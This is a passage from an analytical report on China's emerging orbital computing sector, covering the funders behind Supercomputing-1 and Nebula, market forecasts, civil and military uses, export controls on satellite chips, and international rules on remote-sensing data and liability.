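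Two national industry committees are supposed to help coordinate the work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) led the creation of one in April. ISS Tracker's *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* (2026) describes the other, which first met on 3 June under the guidance of the ministry's electronics department and had already received more than 100 applications. The Academy of Sciences' space cloud has its own group of over 100 organisations (CNIC, 2026). These bodies are all trying to coordinate the same small industry, and their memberships probably overlap.

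The Shanghai Securities News links Supercomputing-1 to China's policy of treating its national computing network as one of "six networks" of strategic infrastructure. S·AIDC says its satellites will serve that network. Infrastructure status probably makes it easier for state banks and local governments to justify an investment. But the network consists mainly of data centres on the ground, and S·AIDC's hope of connecting its satellites to it doesn't make them part of it.

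### Local governments as investors

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, has made the clearest financial commitment. Nebula was founded there on 9 November 2026 with 16 shareholders and registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan (about $224 million). Shareholders have agreed to contribute that amount, but Chinese law generally gives them up to five years to pay it, so the company may have much less cash today.

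According to 冀, three Hefei investment vehicles hold 16%, 13.33% and 13.33% of the company. Their combined stake is almost 43%, or about 640 million yuan, although the vehicles may include other investors' money. Funds connected to the province also own shares. Geovis, a listed company that sells satellite data and services, holds 13.33%. The chip designer Hygon and the server maker Sugon hold 4.67% each.

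Some of these shareholders also expect to be suppliers. Hygon makes processors, Sugon makes servers and a Sugon affiliate makes cooling equipment, so they could earn money by selling hardware to Nebula even if Nebula never makes a profit. Hefei's funds don't have this second source of income, though the city could gain jobs and tax revenue. The city already has more than 190 space companies and institutions.

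At Forethought's figure of $1,500 per kilogram for current launch prices, launching a thousand 150 kg satellites would cost $225 million. That would use all of the capital and leave nothing to build the satellites. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Nebula's partners are also setting up an industry fund, but a large constellation would still need much more money than its founders have promised.

Space.IDC has a larger headline figure of 10 billion yuan, the value of the credit agreements STAR.VISION has signed with two state-owned banks. At least 1 billion yuan is for the first phase. Mediasat concludes that the funding is "already lined up", but credit agreements usually set conditions on borrowing, and the company would have to repay any loans from income that Space.IDC doesn't yet have.

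Shanghai is setting up a fund for satellite internet with money from the city, its districts and private investors. In Beijing, Shijingshan district has promised S·AIDC's industry better support policies, according to 孙, whose report gives no sum. The Shanghai Securities News says the project's results may be used in running the city and monitoring its environment. A Beijing government office is therefore a likely first customer, but it would have little need for the speed of processing images in orbit, since a satellite photographing Beijing can usually send the raw picture straight to a nearby station.

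### Reasons for building them

Supporters make a strong case for processing satellite data in orbit, but a much weaker one that computing there would relieve pressure on China's electricity supply. The main reasons for processing data in orbit are that some images never reach the ground and that those taken over the oceans take a long time to arrive. China also plans networks of thousands of satellites flying fairly close together, and Huang Cong of the National Satellite Meteorological Center says in The Straits Times that on-board computers could adjust the satellites' positions when space weather changes, without waiting for commands from the ground.

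One argument for computing in space is that data centres on the ground are using more electricity. China Securities Journal cites CAICT figures showing that China's data centres used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 18% more than the year before. CAICT expects them to use 500 to 700 billion in 2030. 周 (2026) reports that Zhao Ce, an official at the industry ministry, lists cheap energy among the advantages of computing in space, along with wide coverage and on-the-spot processing.

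But the planned constellations are far too small to affect those totals noticeably. A thousand satellites like Libra, each using 10 kilowatts continuously, would consume about 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, less than 0.05% of what China's data centres used in 2025. Only orbital data centres on the scale of the Beijing institute's plan could change the totals noticeably, and they would be economical only if launch prices fell below today's.

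Coverage is a better argument, though it has limits. Yan Zhiyong of China Telecom's cloud company told a forum that 70% of the world's land and 95% of its oceans have no network. ADA Space has used models in orbit to control a robot on the ground, a service that could one day work in such places. But a user there would still need a satellite connection, and a satellite with a link to the ground could pass the request to an ordinary data centre. The computer in orbit helps most when the satellite has no link to the ground.

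Industrial policy is another motive. Nebula and Xingshu are both meant to use Chinese-made processors, and the July satellite associated with Three-Body already carries one. Government-backed constellations give Chinese chip companies customers and a chance to test their products in orbit. Those benefits could justify the spending for the governments in Beijing or Hefei even if the satellites earn little, but they wouldn't help a private company such as S·AIDC cover its costs.

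### Doubts from inside the industry

Some supporters of the industry have given blunt warnings about it. Gao Hui, a deputy chief engineer at the satellite maker GalaxySpace, told the June conference that space computing has to pay for itself or nobody will see its value. 冀 quotes an industry figure who sees no point in trying to run a trillion-parameter model in space within three years and would rather wait for reusable rockets, laser links and better power supplies. Xie Lina of CAICT ranks China among the world leaders, but told Global Times that the field is at an early stage and needs a pragmatic approach (*Chinese cities make forays into space computing*, 2026).

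Filings by Nebula's shareholders are more useful evidence than conference speeches, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks. Geovis and other shareholders warned that the main technologies haven't gone through large-scale engineering tests in orbit and that the business model is untested in the market. They also warned of long construction times, financing risks and cost overruns. Investors seemed untroubled, as Geovis's shares rose by more than 15% in the five trading days after the announcement on 3 November, and Hygon's by more than 11%.

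Liu Yaoqi, a researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, has suggested that in 10 or 20 years a fisherman might ask a satellite where to find tuna. The satellite would look for the fish with a camera that records many colours, then recommend a place, a hook and a market. The developer of the service might keep 10%. Such a business would depend more on what the customer wants than on the computer, since the fisherman wouldn't care whether the analysis was done in orbit or on the ground.

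### Two forecasts for 2030

The Shanghai Securities News gives two forecasts for the space computing market in 2030 without reconciling them. CCID Consulting expects the worldwide market to reach about $16 billion, up from about $300 million in 2020, while the broker Changjiang Securities expects the industry to reach about $100 billion. The newspaper defines only the broker's figure, which covers hardware and infrastructure, systems integration and operation, and services that use the results.

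A total for a whole supply chain can count the same money several times. Suppose a company sells $1 million of chips to a satellite maker, which sells the satellite to an operator for $5 million. The operator sells $8 million of computing to a mapping firm, which sells $10 million of maps. Adding the sales gives $24 million, although the final customers paid only $10 million. Changjiang may have corrected for this, but the article has no information on it.

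CCID's figure may cover only computing equipment and services in space, and leave out rockets, ordinary satellite parts and the final products. Its starting figure of $300 million in 2020 probably includes conventional on-board computers, because hardly anyone was selling AI computing in orbit then. Growing from $300 million to $16 billion in ten years requires an average of 49% a year.

CAICT expects China's space computing industry alone to exceed 250 billion yuan (about $36.6 billion) in 2030, according to Xinhua. That is more than twice CCID's figure for the entire world, so the two organisations can't be measuring the same thing. It is also 25 times Space.IDC's credit line. None of the three forecasts shows how much a forestry agency or a city government would pay for analysis done in orbit.

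## Civil and military uses and the rules that apply

A forestry agency or a city government would presumably pay more for analysis in orbit if it needed the answer quickly. The uses announced for Supercomputing-1 vary widely in how urgent they are. The table gives rough estimates of the urgency of these uses and some related jobs.

| Use | How soon the user needs a result | What one 4-metre satellite could offer |
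|---|---|---|
| Wildfires | Minutes, while the fire is spreading | A detailed map if it happens to pass, but no dependable warning |
| Floods | Hours for rescue, days for damage claims | A map of the flooded area once the clouds clear |
| Land and resource surveys | Months | About one clear set of pictures of China a year |
| Illegal mining or building | Days to weeks | New clearings and large buildings |
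| Farming | Days | Differences within fields, if the camera records near-infrared |
| Algae and muddy water | Hours to days | Large patches, photographed every few days |
| Ships | Minutes to hours | Positions of large ships, but no continuous tracking |
| City management | Minutes for traffic, months for planning | New construction, but not traffic |

Land surveys are the use that suits the satellite best. If it photographs China for ten minutes a day along a strip 20 km wide, it covers about 85,000 square kilometres daily and the whole country in 113 days. If clouds spoil two pictures in three, a complete clear set takes nearly a year, which would still be useful because China updates its national land survey annually. But land surveys also need the on-board computer least, because the satellite could send down each day's raw pictures in about one pass, and an official who accuses a mine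 of illegal digging would want the picture itself as evidence.

Some marine uses need a different camera. Finding tuna, for example, would require one that records many narrow bands of colour, according to Global Times' *Building computing power in space*.

### A wildfire near Beijing

If a fire starts at a random time in the hills north of Beijing, and Supercomputing-1 comes within range about every three and a half days, as estimated earlier, the average wait for a picture is 42 hours. On-board analysis could then deliver the result in 3 minutes instead of 12, which would shorten the total time from the start of the fire to the result by about 0.4%.

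If the satellite happens to pass at the right moment, nine minutes can matter to a crew working near a fire, because a front moving at 3 km an hour advances 450 metres in that time. But the crew would also need to know where the front was an hour later, and the satellite wouldn't be back for days. Smoke may also hide the front from a visible-light camera.

Geostationary weather satellites already photograph all of China every 10 to 15 minutes. Their infrared pixels are about 2 km wide or more, so they can detect a large fire but can't map it well. The most realistic use for Supercomputing-1 is to add detail after another satellite has detected a fire, or to map the burnt area afterwards.

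S·AIDC's planned thousand satellites could reduce the average interval between passes to five minutes. However, if their orbits all took them overhead in mid-morning, a fire that started in the hot, dry afternoon would not be imaged until the next day. The company would therefore need to spread its satellites over several orbits so that they pass at different local times.

On-board analysis may also help in a disaster, because disasters can destroy local communications, as Chen, Song and Zhang point out in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A data centre in Beijing might then have a map but be unable to send it to a crew on the ground. A satellite could send the result directly, but only to a crew with a suitable terminal.

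### Why armed forces want the same functions

People's Daily's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026) lists forest fires, floods and "maritime rights protection" (海洋维权) as situations in which a wait of hours is too long. Maritime rights protection usually means watching and confronting foreign vessels in waters that China claims. The China Coast Guard does much of this work, and it has answered to the Central Military Commission since 2018.

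Speed matters even more against a warship, because the area it could be hiding in grows with the square of the delay:

search area = π × (speed × delay)²

The table applies this to a ship moving at 30 knots (56 km an hour), using the delivery times estimated earlier for a picture of the Indian Ocean.

| Method | Delay | Farthest the ship could have gone | Search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis on the ground | 5 h 41 min | 316 km | 313,000 km² |
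| On-board analysis, no relay | 5 h 31 min | 307 km | 295,000 km² |
| On-board analysis and a relay | 4 min | 3.7 km | 43 km² |

On-board analysis alone reduces the search area by only 6%. With a relay, the area becomes about 7,000 times smaller, so a navy would have as much reason as a fire service to want a linked constellation.

According to Asia Times, pictures a few hours old may be useless against warships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers, so ordinary satellite images are mostly limited to fixed targets such as airfields. It adds that a detection made in orbit would still need to be checked against data from drones, long-range radar or other sensors before it could guide a weapon.

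Armed forces also have to plan for attacks on their ground stations. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, argues that processing data near the sensor would help a mission continue after such an attack. The result would still have to reach the ground, but a short message to a portable terminal could be enough. *Orbital Computing as the Integrating Node of Multi-Domain Operations* (2026) also argues for processing in orbit, because satellites' sensors now collect more data than military communication satellites can carry.

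Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ng (*AI's next frontier?*, 2026) that faster interpretation of Earth-observation data is the clearest national-security benefit of computing in space, and that the biggest obstacle was whether customers would pay for it. A navy might pay to get results minutes sooner, but a land-survey office doesn't need that speed.

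### What is known about military use in China

Neither S·AIDC nor CAS Space has announced a military role for Supercomputing-1, and no published source describes one. On its own, the satellite would be poorly suited to tracking a fleet because its camera has a resolution of 4 metres and it takes several days to return to the same place.

The US government is concerned about China's satellites as a whole. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* of July 2026 says that China's military "benefits from" more than 510 satellites capable of surveillance, which improve its ability to detect American aircraft carriers. SatNews (2025) writes that China "operates" them, and Mint's *China closes the satellite gap in space race with the US* says that the military "has access to" them. The Space Force's wording could cover satellites that the military doesn't own. If the count includes such satellites,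 Supercomputing-1 could be among them simply because it has a camera.

Commercial satellites have already served military customers. According to the Space Force, Russian private military companies bought images from the Chinese company Spacety to support fighting in Ukraine. Mint reports that the US State Department has also accused Chinese companies of supplying images that Iran could use to target American forces. These uses depended on who received the images and required no special military equipment on the satellites.

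ITIF's *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (2026) argues that the policy of military-civil fusion lets China's military take over commercial technology without the purchasing procedures that constrain the US military. If that is right, S·AIDC's civil plans don't determine how the government might use the satellite in a crisis. But the argument applies to every Chinese imaging company, so it isn't evidence about this satellite in particular.

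Claims about the Three-Body satellites go further and have weaker support. NSDPI describes the constellation as primarily strategic and links it to jamming and cyberattacks on other countries' space systems. The study relies on secondary sources and gives a planned size of over 2,000 satellites, twice the developers' figure. Published descriptions of the first twelve satellites mention AI computers, laser links and gamma-ray detectors, but no jammers. The satellites' image analysis could certainly help a military user, but that is a much more modest claim than NSDPI's.

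### The Diting satellites

Three other satellites launched on the same rocket as Supercomputing-1 have a more obvious military use. 付 describes these Diting satellites, from a company in Tianjin, as commercial satellites for monitoring the radio spectrum. They are part of the first Chinese constellation to collect commercial radio data with three satellites in formation, and are meant to locate transmitters quickly and precisely.

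Satellites in formation usually locate a ship by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. If a ship's radar pulse arrives at satellite A ten microseconds before satellite B, the ship is 3 km closer to A. All the places on the sea that fit this difference form a curve. Comparing A with C gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The method works through cloud and at night, but only if the ship is transmitting.

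A telecoms regulator could use this to find a source of interference. A fisheries agency could find a boat that has stopped broadcasting its position but left its radar on, and a navy could find a warship in the same way. An imaging satellite could also use the position to aim its camera instead of searching thousands of square kilometres of sea.

English-language launch reports make this easy to overlook. *Kinetica-1 successfully launches 9 satellites as China completes 6 orbital launches* (Deng, 2026) summarises the payloads as remote sensing, disaster prevention, scientific experiments, AI computing and communications. Yicai mentions space environment monitoring, but not locating transmitters. Nobody has said that the Diting satellites will work with Supercomputing-1.

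### China's rules on satellite data

Chinese mapping rules limit images for public use to a resolution no finer than half a metre. Supercomputing-1's pixels are 4 metres wide, so resolution shouldn't prevent S·AIDC from selling the satellite's images. China also issued interim measures in 2018 that separate public from classified remote-sensing data, but it wrote them mainly for civil satellites funded by the central government.

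Rules based on image resolution don't fit the results of on-board processing well. A daily list of which naval ships have left a harbour could be sensitive, even though a 4-metre-resolution image of the harbour may be harmless. Officials would have to rely on broader laws. The State Secrets Law can cover information in any form, and the Data Security Law of 2021 sets extra duties for "important data", judged partly by the harm a leak could cause.

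The Data Security Law mainly covers data processing within China's territory, and a satellite is outside any country's territory. But under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its register. China could probably apply its data rules to Supercomputing-1's computer for that reason, and could certainly apply them to S·AIDC's offices and ground equipment.

International registration will reveal little about the satellite. Countries have to tell the UN each object's basic orbit and general function, but the function can be described in a single phrase, and there is no fixed deadline. On 30 December 2024, China sent the details of 179 objects launched in 2023, according to a UN registration document (2025). At that pace, Supercomputing-1's entry might not appear until late 2027.

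### What a photographed country can claim

No country needs permission to photograph another from space. In return, the UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing offer the photographed country access to the results. The principles aren't a binding treaty, and they cover only remote sensing for managing natural resources, improving land use and protecting the environment, so they don't apply to military reconnaissance.

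Principle XII covers three kinds of material, which the principles define separately:

- Primary data are the raw data from the sensor that reach the ground by radio, film, tape or other means.
- Processed data are the products made from primary data to make them usable.
- Analysed information comes from interpreting processed data together with other data and knowledge.

A photographed country should get primary and processed data as soon as they are produced, without discrimination and at a reasonable cost. It should also get any available analysed information held by a state that takes part in remote sensing.

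Suppose Supercomputing-1 photographs a fire near Nairobi, sends down only the fire's position and deletes the image. On a literal reading of the principles, Kenya could not claim the raw image, because data that never reach the ground aren't primary data. There may be no processed data either, since these have to come from primary data. The fire's position seems to count as analysed information, but it might be held only by a private company, and Principle XII mentions only information held by states.

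Kenya could answer that the drafters of the 1986 principles didn't foresee on-board processing, and that an operator shouldn't escape the rule by moving its computer into orbit. Principle XIV would help Kenya, because it makes states responsible for ensuring that private operators follow the principles. But even on this reading, the principles don't require an operator to keep an image until someone asks for it.

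Kenya has a stronger claim to the warning itself. Under Principle XI, a state that has processed data or analysed information useful to a country facing a natural disaster should pass it on as promptly as possible. On-board analysis could make that duty easier to fulfil, although Kenya would have no image to check the warning against.

### Export controls and the chips in Chinese satellites

The US requires a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Since October 2023, the main test has been a score called total processing performance:

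score = TOPS × number of bits in each operation

A chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 600 TOPS at 8 bits. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area. The US government has changed its policy on granting licences several times, so a high score doesn't always mean a ban.

- A 40-TOPS chip like the one assumed in the earlier examples scores 320.
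- A single chip with Three-Body's highest figure, 744 TOPS, would score 5,952.
- Two chips of 372 TOPS each would score 2,976, below the main limit.
- An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000.

S·AIDC could search Supercomputing-1's pictures with a small model running on a chip far below the US export limit. Other US rules could still apply. Exporters need licences to sell many less powerful products to Chinese military users, and the US generally refuses to license exports to China of radiation-hardened chips and parts specially designed for spacecraft.

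S·AIDC hasn't said where its processor comes from. Some other Chinese satellites use domestic chips. Earlier satellites in the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications' programme, for example, carried a commercial Huawei AI board. Hygon and Sugon, two of Nebula's shareholders, have been on the US Entity List since 2019, so their suppliers need a licence to sell them most American technology.

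Experts disagree about how far China still depends on foreign parts. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, considers China basically self-sufficient in radiation-hardened chips, though behind leading Western firms. In People's Daily, Guo Liang of CAICT warns that China is a generation behind in high-end radiation-resistant AI chips and that foreign suppliers could cut off some core components. Both views can be right if China makes the simpler hardened chips that control a satellite but lags in those that run large models. *Space-based Computing Chips*, a Chinese review, predicts wider use of ordinary commercial parts, which would make the gap in radiation-resistant chips less important.

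Wang Pei of STAR.AI, another company planning a computing constellation, presents space as a way around the restrictions. He told Ng that a network built on Chinese chips would not depend on imported hardware. But those chips would work equally well on the ground, and putting them in orbit does not increase their supply.

### Responsibility for a wrong alert

A county might evacuate a village unnecessarily if the satellite reports a fire that doesn't exist, and people could die if it misses a real one. Neither the space treaties nor the 1986 principles include a rule on who is responsible for an automated result.

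The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching country pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. Lawyers generally take this to mean physical damage, such as debris falling on a house. A victim could argue that a false message from the satellite also caused damage, but the satellite would have caused it only indirectly, through the recipient's decision to act on the message.

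If an agency orders an evacuation because of an inaccurate AI result, any claims would fall under ordinary contract and tort law. The agency could sue S·AIDC if their contract promised a certain accuracy, though sellers of satellite data often exclude such promises. A villager has no contract and would normally have to prove that someone was at fault under China's Civil Code. Possible defendants include S·AIDC, the model's supplier, and the agency that ordered the evacuation without checking the result.

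Fault would be hard to prove if the satellite had deleted the image, because a bad calibration, a weak model and a misleading patch of smoke can all produce the same false alert. For each alert, a contract could require the operator to keep an image clip, the model's version and its confidence score, which together would take up less than 50 kilobytes. A missed fire leaves no alert to investigate, so the operator would also have to keep the images in which the software found nothing.
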